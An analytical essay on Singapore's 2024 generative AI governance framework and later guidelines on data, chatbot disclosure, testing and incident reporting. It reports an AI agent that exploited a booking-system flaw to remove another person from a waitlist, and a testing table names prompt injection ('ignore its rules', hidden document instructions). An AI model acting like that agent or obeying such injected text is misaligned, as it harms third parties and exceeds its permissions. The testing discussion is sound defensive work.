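# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024)

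## Where the nine dimensions came from

Two Singaporean bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* on 30 May 2024. It is a voluntary policy document about models that produce text, images or other media. The framework centres on nine areas of action, or "dimensions", that range from accountability towards users to the retraining of workers. IMDA and the Foundation want readers to consider all nine together, and they see roles for policymakers, industry, researchers and the general public.

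Singapore already had an AI framework for a narrower audience. IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, released the first edition in January 2019 and the second in January 2020. The AI Verify Foundation's web page about the frameworks describes this earlier guidance as a resource for private sector organisations that deploy AI. It was not legally binding, as Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) noted. It covered what IMDA now calls traditional AI, meaning models that predict or classify, such as one that flags fraudulent payments. Its two principles, as IMDA (2020) summarised them, were that AI-assisted decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric.

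The Singapore government's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) concentrated on four areas: internal governance, decision-making models, operations management and customer relationship management. A single company can handle all of these itself, for instance by setting up a committee to review its credit-scoring model. The 2024 framework also covers matters that no company can handle alone, such as deciding whether copyright law permits training on novels or running a national research programme. IMDA and the Foundation incorporated the older guidance into the new document as the groundwork for one of the nine dimensions, trusted development and deployment.

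IMDA both regulates and promotes the industry the framework covers. In the framework's closing pages, the agency describes itself as wearing "three concurrent hats". As economic developer, it helps businesses go digital and funds research; as regulator, it oversees data, AI and digital infrastructure; and as "social leveller", it tries to bring everyone into digital life. IMDA presents this combination as a strength because it can weigh AI governance against the effects on the economy and society. A sceptic could equally call it a conflict of interest, because an agency charged with promoting growth also decides how far protections may limit it. The three roles help explain what the framework contains. Support for small businesses and digital literacy lessons, both part of the ninth dimension, are only loosely connected to risk and clearly reflect IMDA's roles as developer and leveller.

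IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to build open-source tools for testing AI. The Foundation is IMDA's wholly owned, not-for-profit subsidiary, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim in *Singapore announces proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, the official announcement as published on Microsoft's site, lists seven "premier" members who steer the work, namely IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the Singaporean investment company Temasek. More than 50 general members joined at the start. The Foundation's toolkit, AI Verify, could then run technical tests only on models that classify or estimate from tables and images, so it could not test a chatbot. In mid-2023, then, Singapore had a guidance document and a testing tool that IMDA had both designed for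 an earlier kind of AI.

### The case for trust

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation give their reasons briefly, in the executive summary. As a series of steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Generative AI worsens some old risks, such as bias and misuse, and adds new ones: hallucination (a model produces convincing falsehoods), copyright infringement, and value misalignment (a model's behaviour departs from human intentions and values).
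2. People take up AI with confidence only where they trust it.
3. The problems are interconnected, so no single measure can deal with them.
4. Policymakers and industry should therefore design guardrails and room for innovation together.

The evidence for the claim about risk comes mostly from *Generative AI*, a discussion paper that IMDA, Aicadium and the Foundation published in June 2023. Among the many cases it describes, language models had given wrong medical answers and made up stories of sexual harassment, and Samsung employees had reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Security researchers had also used plain English prompts to produce a complete cyberattack, from the phishing email to the malicious program, without writing any code themselves.

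These cases show that the risks are real, but they are weaker evidence that the risks are new. The 2024 framework counts copyright infringement and value alignment as new risks. Yet IMDA and Aicadium had written in 2023 that web scraping "exacerbated the existing concerns" about copyright, and that designers had always struggled to turn their aims into precise instructions. They also described hallucination as ordinary model error in an unusually persuasive form, and preferred the word "confabulation" because it does not imply a mind. Much of the change was in scale. Many companies now build on the same few foundation models (large general-purpose models), so a fault in one can pass into every product that depends on it.

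IMDA and the Foundation offer no argument for the premise about trust. The discussion paper describes trust as the "most critical outcome" and predicts a virtuous cycle in which trustworthy AI spurs innovation and wider use, but it contains no survey or other measure of how far trust drives adoption. It even contains some evidence against the premise, because it describes people using generative AI without waiting for assurances. IMDA and Aicadium observe that the public had taken to the technology while understanding little of how it worked, and they mention people who used chatbots as search engines without checking the answers. The premise is easier to believe of a hospital or a bank, which has confidential records to protect and a regulator to satisfy, and perhaps IMDA had such adopters in mind.

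The framework gives better support for its claim that the dimensions are interconnected, though this support is spread across its later chapters. Outside testers need common standards, which developers and governments have yet to agree on. Those standards depend on evaluation methods that are still inadequate and need more research. A company that builds on someone else's model cannot judge the model's risks unless the developer discloses them. These links support the conclusion that a government would get poor results if it acted on only one dimension. They do not establish that nine is the right number of dimensions or that all nine matter equally, and IMDA and the Foundation do not rank them.

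In the final step, IMDA and the Foundation write that a trusted ecosystem gives "maximal space for innovation", which suggests that protecting users also helps innovation. A few lines later they call for "a careful balance" between protecting users and driving innovation, which makes sense only if the two can conflict. Protection probably helps innovation in some cases and hinders it in others. A standard disclosure sheet may cost a developer little and win it customers, while a long test before release could delay a product for months. The framework has no general method for telling these cases apart.

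### From six dimensions to nine

The 2023 discussion paper by IMDA and Aicadium began with six risks: mistakes and hallucinations; privacy and confidentiality; disinformation, toxicity and cyber-threats; copyright; embedded bias; and values and alignment. It then proposed six policy dimensions, three fewer than the 2024 framework: accountability, data use, model development and deployment, assurance and evaluation, safety and alignment research, and generative AI for public good. These dimensions follow the life of a model, from training data through development to outside testing, with accountability as the base and research and public benefit as longer-term work. They do not match the six risks one to one. Bias, for example, comes up under both data use and evaluation.

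IMDA and Aicadium acknowledged prominent experts' warnings that very powerful AI might threaten human existence, and agreed that somebody should monitor its development. But they wrote that their paper would focus on models with immediate effects on trust and safety.

Three subjects that later became dimensions were already minor topics in the paper. Content labelling was part of accountability. IMDA and Aicadium wanted AI companies and social media platforms to detect and mark AI-generated material, so that readers could judge it and platforms could act when harmful content spread. Vulnerability reporting, which means telling a software maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it, appeared only in a parenthesis under evaluation, as one of several cybersecurity practices that AI testers might adopt. Security was even more scattered. The "cyber-threats" on the list of risks were mainly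 criminals using AI to attack other people. Attacks on the models themselves came up in passing, for instance in a warning that someone could reconstruct private training data by querying a model.

IMDA and the Foundation gave each of these subjects its own dimension in the draft framework of 16 January 2024. They also moved the proposal for standard information sheets about models, which IMDA and Aicadium had compared to nutrition labels in 2023, from accountability to development and deployment. This left accountability focused more narrowly on who answers to the end-user when something goes wrong. The table lists each dimension's aim and its place in the earlier paper.

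| Dimension (2024) | Aim | Place in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Give each party in the supply chain reason to act responsibly towards end-users | Accountability |
| Data | Ensure good training data and treat personal and copyright material fairly | Data use |
| Trusted Development and Deployment | Adopt common safety practices, evaluate models and disclose the results | Model development and deployment; "nutrition labels" came from accountability |
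| Incident Reporting | Learn of flaws and failures in time to fix them | A remark under assurance and evaluation |
| Testing and Assurance | Have third parties test AI systems to common standards | Assurance and evaluation |
| Security | Protect models against new kinds of attack | Scattered mentions |
| Content Provenance | Let people see where content came from | Labelling, under accountability |
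| Safety and Alignment R&D | Speed up research on aligning models with human intentions and values | Safety and alignment research |
| AI for Public Good | Widen access, improve public services, train workers and limit environmental costs | Generative AI for public good |

IMDA and the Foundation do not explain the split in the draft. One plausible reason is that each new dimension could build on existing work. Software companies had long-established routines for security and reporting flaws, and an industry coalition was already writing an open standard for content provenance. The draft also drew on practical work from the intervening months. Smart Cities World's *Singapore collaborates on generative AI framework* mentions a catalogue of safety evaluations for generative models and IMDA's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, a programme of trial tests that was still running.

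Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, presented the draft at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Teo explained the choice of venue in an interview in The Star's *Singapore seeks international feedback on new governance framework for generative AI* (2024), saying that no country could govern AI alone and that in such a new field "somebody has to offer something". Teo added that governance was still largely a matter of setting principles, because organisations were still working out what to use generative AI for. After 2019, sectors such as finance and healthcare had built their own guidance on the original framework, and Teo expected them to do so again.

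### The consultation and the final text

The consultation ran from 16 January to 15 March 2024. In the final version, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation thank 37 contributors listed under industry, 29 government bodies, research institutions and associations, and 19 individuals. The contributors include AI developers such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and bodies that represent rights-holders, such as the Motion Picture Association and the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry. They also include the US Department of Commerce, Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and civil society groups such as the Centre for AI and Digital Policy. The list has no evident trade union or consumers' association, which is a little odd given how much the framework discusses workers and end-users.

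Some contributors published their responses. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), whose members would carry out some of the independent checks on AI systems, did so in *Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). ACCA agreed with all nine dimensions and with treating them as connected, since the provenance of content, for example, affects the quality of any outside data that an organisation uses. The draft covered how to test and who should do it, and ACCA's main request was to add "what to test". A generative AI product may combine another company's model, data from the open internet, a cloud host and human reviewers. ACCA warned that unless the parties agree which of these an assurance engagement covers, they may hold quite different ideas of what the assurer should have checked.

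BSA (2024), the software industry's trade group and a member of the Foundation, had more objections. It pointed out that the draft never explicitly mentioned a risk-based approach, although IMDA and Aicadium had promised one in 2023. It wanted obligations to apply only to high-risk uses, such as decisions about credit or employment, and wanted each company's duties to match what it controls. It asked Singapore to keep the copyright exception that lets developers train on lawfully accessed works. BSA also opposed any requirement for third-party testing, arguing that internal teams independent of the developers could find problems without exposing trade secrets.

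Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, went further on copyright. CCIA (2024) asked IMDA to delete the passage about consent from copyright owners, arguing that Singapore's Copyright Act requires no such consent. It also asked IMDA to remove the references to European Union legislation, since nobody could yet know how those laws would work in practice.

The final version keeps all nine dimensions of the draft, with the same names and in the same order. Most changes to the running text are a phrase or a sentence long. This comparison covers only the running text because the archived copy of the draft, AGORA's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), may lack footnotes and boxes.

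IMDA and the Foundation kept the passage on copyright consent and the references to EU law. They added that the copyright concerns are particularly about "remuneration and licensing", which brings payment into the main text without settling the question. On disclosure, they made the list of items that developers should publish a standard baseline for all models, and invited makers of advanced or customised models to consider publishing more. On incident reporting, the final text acknowledges that AI incidents vary widely and calls for alignment with existing reporting regimes, so that a bank, for example, would not face two sets of rules for one failure.

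IMDA and the Foundation changed only a few words in the chapter on safety research, but those words concern the boundary that IMDA and Aicadium had drawn in 2023. In the draft, human control over AI must keep pace with potential risks, "including catastrophic risks". The final version refers to "both present risks (e.g., bias, hallucination) and future catastrophic risks".

The testing chapter gained wording about the scope of third-party tests and about how they complement a company's internal tests. ACCA had asked for something like the first addition and BSA for something like the second. This proves little about their influence, because IMDA and the Foundation thank their contributors as a group and do not link any change to a particular submission. Several others among the 85 contributors listed may have made the same points.

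## Responsibility, data and disclosure

### Accountability

Several companies are usually behind a generative AI product, so a user harmed by it may not know which one to turn to. In their chapter on accountability, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation recommend that these companies divide the precautions among themselves in advance, according to what each controls, and that users have a way to obtain redress if something still goes wrong.

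The first stage is based on a practice in cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish "shared responsibility" models, which set out the security measures that the cloud provider takes and those it leaves to the customer. The provider might guard the data centre, for instance, while the customer decides which employees may log in. By 2024 some providers had begun to extend these models to AI, though mostly for security. IMDA and the Foundation want to extend them to other safety problems, with model developers taking the lead because they know their own models best. Developers would then draft their own duties, and IMDA and the Foundation do not discuss who would review those duties.

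The division of responsibility also depends on the kind of model. A company that uses a closed model over the internet cannot alter its inner workings. With an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the company can retrain it and run its own copy, so it takes on more responsibility. For example, IMDA and the Foundation say the company should download models only from reputable platforms, in case someone has tampered with them.

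In a hypothetical case, a bank in Singapore downloads an open-weights model, connects it to the bank's product documents and runs it as a chatbot on rented cloud servers. A customer asks whether closing a fixed deposit early costs anything. The chatbot wrongly answers that it does not, and the customer closes the deposit and loses S$5,000 in interest.

The cloud provider controls the servers and their security but not what the chatbot tells people. The model's developer chose the training data and decided how much to publish about it, but cannot monitor or correct the bank's copy of the model. The bank picked the model, supplied the documents, set the filters and ran the tests, and it could have had the chatbot refer every question about penalties to a human. If each party's duties depend on how much it controls, most of them fall to the bank, which seems right.

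The principle is less useful if the bank took every reasonable precaution. Suppose the error came from a flaw in the training data that the developer knew about and never disclosed. The developer no longer controlled the model, and the bank, which did, was unaware of the flaw. ACT (2026), an industry group that responded to a later Singapore consultation on personal data, proposed that responsibility for a risk should rest with whoever has both the knowledge and the practical ability to deal with it, but here nobody has both. IMDA and the Foundation acknowledge in a footnote that the details of allocation "will need to be worked out gradually". Even assigning every precaution to a party would not settle who repays the S$5,000 when all of them have done their share and the error still occurs.

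On redress, IMDA and the Foundation first consider indemnities. Developers including Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to cover certain risks for users of their products, such as third-party copyright claims. IMDA and the Foundation read this as implicit acceptance of responsibility for training data and for how people use the models. The offer may equally be a sales tool, since companies hesitate to buy a product that could get them sued. Either way, the indemnities do not help the bank's customer, whose complaint is not about copyright.

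IMDA and the Foundation also suggest updating the law. They cite two European Union directives, unfinished at the time, that would make it easier to prove that an AI product had caused damage. Only one survives; the other, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have let courts presume that an AI system caused the damage unless the defendant rebutted this, according to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, as IAPP reported in *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025), and formally withdrew it that October.

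The EU adopted the other text, a revision of its product liability rules, in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that three had finished by late summer and twelve had drafts. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts AI systems as products, so a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective system even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, according to Reed Smith, so part of the idea behind the withdrawn directive has survived.

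The surviving directive would not help the bank's customer even if the bank were in the EU, because it excludes purely financial loss. It covers death or injury, damaged property and the loss of non-professional data, according to a European Parliament summary. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same exclusion for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses such agents cause. The European Parliament and Council do not treat information as a product, so a court might also have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is defective software or just wrong information. The withdrawn directive might have helped more because it dealt with proof rather than a fixed list of harms, but it covered only claims outside the customer's contract with the bank.

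The directive is clearer than the framework about who is liable for defects when a manufacturer builds free, non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product. The manufacturer can be liable for the software's defects, but the software's author cannot. Whether this rule covers a particular open-weights model would depend on how its developer supplies it.

European politicians are now arguing about whether to bring back AI liability rules. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal had left (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). Eight days later, Stanciuc reported that lawmakers were split on the question (*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

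The last form of redress that IMDA and the Foundation mention is no-fault insurance, which pays a claim regardless of who caused the loss, as motor insurance does in some US states. No-fault insurance is the only measure in the chapter that would clearly repay the bank's customer, because nobody would have to trace the error to the bank or the developer. But it fits poorly with the chapter's stated purpose of giving companies an incentive to look after end-users. A bank whose insurer always pays has less reason to test its chatbot, unless the premium rises with its record of errors. IMDA and the Foundation do not discuss premiums or funding and say only that the idea needs further study.

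### Data

Developers train large models on text and images scraped from the web, which typically include personal details and copyrighted works. On personal data, IMDA and the Foundation recommended that regulators explain how existing privacy law applies to generative AI, including when a company needs consent and when an exception applies. They did not propose a new rule, but they wanted more work on privacy-enhancing technologies, such as anonymisation, that let developers use data without exposing the people in it.

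Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission explained how personal data can be used in generative AI in its *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI*, published on 20 July 2026. It had consulted for a month and received responses from 40 organisations, including Google, Meta and HSBC, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore spells out how personal data can be used in GenAI* (2026).

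The guidelines interpret the Personal Data Protection Act 2012, which generally requires consent but makes an exception for publicly available data. Drew Network Asia's *PDPC update*, which covers the June draft, describes such data as generally available to the public with few or no access restrictions. A developer may scrape it without consent if a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate in the circumstances.

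Much online data sits behind what the Commission calls a digital barrier, such as a paywall, a registration page or a tool that blocks automated programs. A barrier does not automatically make the data private. According to *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, a developer has to consider the barrier's purpose and effect, the steps needed to get past it, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. If it is reasonably arguable that the data is not public, a developer that goes ahead must put its reasoning in writing. The developer therefore makes the first judgement, but the Commission could examine the written record later.

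The rules differ for data that a company already holds about its own users. If the bank in the example wants to fine-tune its chatbot, or train it further, on past conversations with customers, it should first check whether the Act deems customers to have consented or provides an exception, for instance for business improvement or research. If neither applies, the bank needs consent, and a general statement that it may use data for "new product development" is not enough for large-scale training, as Baker McKenzie explains in *Singapore AI-specific notification requirement* (2026). The bank has to mention AI development expressly. The Commission encourages it to describe the model's functions, the types of data involved, how it will use the data and how customers can refuse. The bank also cannot refuse to serve people who withhold consent to training that goes beyond what the service reasonably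 needs.

Josephine Teo, by then Minister for Digital Development and Information, gave a similar example in *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival* (2026). A customer service team that wants to train a model on recorded calls could amend its privacy policy and change the script staff read when asking for consent.

The guidelines are advisory, and a company needs an AI-specific notice only if it relies on consent, though Tabla, a Singapore newspaper, described these notices as mandatory. The Act that the guidelines interpret is binding, however. A company that relies on a vague notice to train a model risks a finding that it never obtained valid consent, and Rajah & Tann Asia expect the guidelines to play a key role in any such assessment.

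The guidelines also distinguish between the company that builds a product and the company that offers it to the public, which IMDA and the Foundation had both called the "application deployer". The Commission calls them system providers and system deployers, and treats model providers as a third group. Deployers bear the primary responsibility for ensuring that a system meets the Act's requirements, and they must get enough information from their suppliers to judge its safeguards. If the bank's chatbot leaked a customer's account details, the bank would therefore be primarily responsible, even if another firm had built the system. That responsibility would not cover bad advice about deposits, which is not a matter of data protection.

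People have a right to correct personal data that an organisation holds about them, but a developer cannot easily edit one fact in a trained model. The Commission expects companies to remove the data before the next round of training and to consider filtering the model's output in the meantime. Computer Weekly reported a broader concern from Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore that AI systems increasingly infer things about people that go far beyond the details they agreed to share. A consent notice can hardly describe these inferences before they are made.

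IMDA and the Foundation set out the competing claims about copyright without taking a side. Copyright owners want payment, licences and the right to opt out of legal exceptions for machine learning, because they fear that models trained on their work will compete with them. Others argue that training does not infringe copyright because it does not copy the creative expression in a work. They add that getting consent from every owner would be hard, and that models might perform worse without the material. IMDA and the Foundation recommend open dialogue and solutions "in line with market realities". In Singapore this favours developers in practice, because the Copyright Act already has the exception for training that BSA asked the government to keep, and developers can go on using it while the dialogue continues.

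The advice about data quality is less contentious. Developers should label training data consistently, remove biased or inappropriate material and watch for poisoning, in which an attacker plants false content for a scraper to collect. For example, an attacker could alter Wikipedia pages just before a developer copies the site, leaving the developer with the false version even if moderators soon undo the changes. IMDA and the Foundation also suggest that governments work with local communities to assemble representative datasets, particularly in languages with little digital text, because a private developer may see no profit in it.

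### Development and disclosure

The chapter on trusted development and deployment describes safety practices that were already common in 2024. Developers can make a model's answers safer through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Deployers can filter inputs and outputs. They can also reduce hallucination by connecting the model to trusted documents that it searches before answering, as the imaginary bank did with its product information. Before doing any of this, they should assess the risks of the particular use. IMDA and the Foundation do not prescribe a combination of practices because they consider developers and deployers best placed to choose.

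The difficulty is that outsiders cannot see what a developer has chosen. IMDA and the Foundation propose a standard disclosure, which they compare to a food label, covering seven areas:

1. the types of training data and how the developer processed them
2. the computing infrastructure used for training and, where possible, its environmental impact
3. the evaluations carried out and their main results
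4. safety measures
5. known risks and limitations
6. the intended use
7. how the developer will use and protect user data

A label like this would help the bank compare models before choosing one. It would not show whether the finished chatbot gets the bank's deposit terms right, since that depends on documents and settings the bank added later. Developers may also withhold details to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming their safeguards, so two developers could both fill in all seven areas and still be hard to compare.

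For models that pose potentially high risks, IMDA and the Foundation want developers to disclose more to governments. They suggest that policymakers set risk thresholds above which "additional oversight measures would apply", and mention advanced models with implications for national security or society. They specify neither the thresholds nor the measures, so a developer could not tell from the framework whether its next model would qualify or what would follow if it did. A threshold could be based on the computing power used in training or on a model's performance in tests of dangerous abilities, and these would not necessarily cover the same models.

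In July 2026 IMDA returned to disclosure, this time for consumers, in its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. It asks companies to publish a "chatbot info card", which it likens to a medicine label. Companies use the card to answer four questions that IMDA drew from interviews with local users: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to user data, and how to report a problem.

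| | "Food label" (2024) | Chatbot info card (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | A model | A chatbot offered to customers or the public |
| Comes from | Mainly the model developer | The deployer |
| Written for | Downstream users, such as companies that build on the model | Consumers |
| Content | Seven areas, with the level of detail left open | Four questions, with at least one substantive disclosure for each |
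| Test results | An overview of evaluations and key results | Optional, and a description in words is enough |

The card is voluntary. IMDA "strongly" encourages deployers to meet the minimum, to show users a short safety statement with a link to the card when they first open the chatbot, and to keep the card easy to find afterwards. A substantive disclosure is a specific statement that users can act on, rather than a general assurance such as "We take safety seriously". For example, a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should verify its answers before important decisions qualifies. Many chatbots already display such a warning, so the bar is not high.

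The card leaves out much that was on the food label, including the sources of the training data and environmental impact. Deployers do not have to publish test scores or proprietary details, or vouch for a model developer's internal safety testing, which they often cannot verify. The guidelines do not cover chatbots that only a company's own staff use. These omissions make sense for a consumer in a hurry, but they mean the card cannot replace the label.

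IMDA again puts deployers first because users expect answers from them when something goes wrong. It also says that transparency "enables end-user responsibility". These two ideas conflict in the bank's case. A card would give the customer a channel for complaints, but it would also let the bank point out that it had warned customers to check the chatbot's answers. The guidelines do not specify whether such a warning should reduce what the bank owes.

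Reports differ on how firmly companies have committed. The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for genAI chatbots* reported that Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe would roll out their own cards within 12 months. According to Marketing-Interactive, IMDA said only that these organisations intended to "reference" the guidelines over the next six to 12 months. Teo was a little more specific about Google, saying it would bring together the key information about its Gemini app. In IMDA's *Annex* of company statements, all five companies praise the guidelines or transparency in general, but none promises to publish a card. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* reported that two public bodies, the National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board, also plan to reference the guidelines for their own chatbots. OpenAI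 gave feedback on the guidelines but is not named as an early user.

### Content provenance

Chatbot users know which product they are using, but someone who sees a video on social media may not know whether AI was used to make it. IMDA and the Foundation consider two technical ways to find out.

Digital watermarking hides a signal in the content itself. When a model generates an image, an algorithm alters it in ways that people do not notice, and a matching algorithm can later detect the pattern. Google DeepMind's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature work like this. In 2024 only the company that had inserted a watermark could read it, because the industry lacked common standards. Someone with a suspicious image might have had to try several companies' detectors, because a negative result from one would not have ruled out another company's model.

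Cryptographic provenance attaches a record of the content's origin and edits, and protects that record against undetected changes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe and Microsoft support, is developing an open standard for such records. Any browser or platform that adopts the standard could in principle read the records, whichever company's tool created them. The method can also document genuine photographs, whereas a watermark like SynthID only marks AI output.

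Both methods are fairly easy to defeat. Online tools can strip provenance information, and some platforms remove it when a user uploads a file. A fake without this information looks just like an authentic picture that never had any, so a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is either real or fake. Malicious users may also exploit the technology to make a fake appear authentic. Few members of the public know what the labels mean, and the same "AI-edited" tag might be applied to a photograph from which AI removed a lamp post and to an entire scene that a fraudster generated.

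IMDA and the Foundation therefore recommend standardising which kinds of edit need a label, displaying the information more simply and educating the public. They also want publishers and social media platforms to carry and show this information, since most people see content there. They add that technical solutions will probably need enforcement too, but do not specify what kind.

Singapore has since legislated against some of the worst uses of generative AI. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 prohibits digitally made or altered online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban applies during an election period. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 provides for a commission that victims of online harms, including deceptive fakes, can turn to. Both laws target harmful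 content and the people who spread it, so they can apply to a deepfake that has no watermark or provenance record, but only after somebody has noticed it.

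## Testing, incidents, security, research and public benefit

### Testing and assurance

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation would rather find faults before release than punish misuse afterwards. In 2024, developers had two main ways to look for faults, benchmarking and red teaming. Benchmarking scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In red teaming, people act as hostile users and try to make the model break its rules. IMDA and the Foundation admit that both methods "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. Developers lacked tools for testing dangerous capabilities and for testing models that handle images or sound as well as text. They also had to tailor many tests to a specific model, which made it hard to compare results across models.

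As a starting point, the two bodies cite their October 2023 paper, *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*. It recommended testing language models for robustness (how well they cope with unfamiliar or hostile input), factuality, bias, toxicity and data governance.

IMDA and the Foundation want outside testers to use common benchmarks and tools, followed by formal standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Until those standards exist, outside testers would use the same benchmarks as developers. This weakens the case for hiring them, because a model tuned to pass a benchmark will probably pass again when someone else runs it. IMDA and the Foundation also want a pool of qualified testing firms and eventually an accreditation scheme to ensure competence and independence.

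IMDA released the first tool, Project Moonshot, as an open beta on 31 May 2024, a day after the framework, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). The free software combines benchmarking with red teaming and, unlike the original AI Verify toolkit, can test chatbots.

IMDA and the Foundation then ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot from February to May 2025, pairing 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries, and 12 of them served internal users. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. Most wrote test questions for their own application. They usually had human reviewers or another language model mark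 the answers, and many warned that a model used this way must itself be checked. Participants also found it hard to decide what to test, a subject ACCA had asked IMDA to add to the draft framework.

These findings sit awkwardly with the hope for common benchmarks. If a hospital and a bank each need their own questions, a shared set will not tell a buyer much about either product. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) offers a common method instead. It is voluntary, drew comments from more than 60 companies and covers five risks. The bank with the deposit chatbot might apply it like this:

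| Risk | A test the bank might run |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask about penalties for closing a deposit early and compare the answers with the bank's documents |
| Bias in decision-making | Change only the applicant's gender in a loan enquiry and see whether the recommendation changes |
| Undesirable content | Try to draw out insults or illegal advice, then check that the chatbot still answers harmless questions |
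| Data leakage | Ask for another customer's account details |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Tell the chatbot to ignore its rules, or hide that instruction in a document it reads |

If the chatbot gives wrong answers about penalties, the bank can test each component separately, for instance to see whether the search step found the right document.

IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark because a diagnosis tool needs greater accuracy than a customer enquiry service. This is sensible, but a bank that tolerates one wrong answer in 20 and a bank that tolerates one in 1,000 could both announce that their chatbots had passed.

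Customers may not be able to look up the scores either. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had tested 30 applications by May 2026, according to The Edge Singapore. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, participants publish a case study of their methods, but only the deployer and tester see the results. Regulators may observe unless the participant keeps them out, and they do not certify the product. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to join, and other testers can learn from the case studies, but it does less to build trust among end-users, which was a purpose of outside testing.

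Singapore has also proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which should make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

Josephine Teo announced the accreditation scheme in May 2026, and the Foundation had accredited five firms by 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that accreditation covers specific testing skills and lasts a year. It does not guarantee that a system tested by an accredited firm is safe. The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover a firm's technical competence, track record, finances, operations and business scope. They do not mention independence from the client, although under the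 framework, accreditation was meant to ensure it. A firm that the deployer chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient, a problem that financial auditors also face.

On the same day, IMDA released a second starter kit, for AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that, while booking a gym class for its user, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success. The new kit therefore has testers examine every step the agent took, including the tools it used, the data it opened and whether it kept within its permissions.

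### Incident reporting

Testing will miss some flaws, so IMDA and the Foundation want developers to have a way to learn of them. They distinguish between reporting a vulnerability before it causes harm and reporting an incident after harm has occurred.

Software companies routinely encourage independent researchers to look for vulnerabilities, sometimes for a reward. A researcher who finds one reports it to the company, which typically has 90 days to fix it, publish it and credit the researcher. The company may also add it to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue used by security teams around the world.

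IMDA and the Foundation recommend the same routine for AI, though it suits AI less well than ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the fault has gone, but a developer that retrains a model to refuse a dangerous prompt cannot be sure that it will refuse a reworded version. The developer also cannot repair copies of an open-weights model that people have already downloaded, so publishing the flaw might help attackers more than users.

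For incidents, almost everything depends on the threshold for a formal report. If it is too high, serious failures stay private; if it is too low, regulators receive more reports than they can read. IMDA and the Foundation call the definition of a "severe" incident key but do not supply one. They offer the European Union's AI Act, which the EU is phasing in, as a reference point. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

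- a death or serious damage to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of fundamental rights under EU law
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a medical chatbot gives a million people slightly wrong advice about how often to take a painkiller, and one in 10,000 suffers liver damage. Those 100 serious injuries meet the definition. But the patients would see different doctors, so the provider might never notice a pattern, and then the 15 days would never begin. If the advice instead gave all million people a mild stomach ache, the total harm could be large without any one case being serious. A threshold based on the number of people affected would cover this, but it could also trigger a flood of reports, because chatbots make small mistakes all the time.

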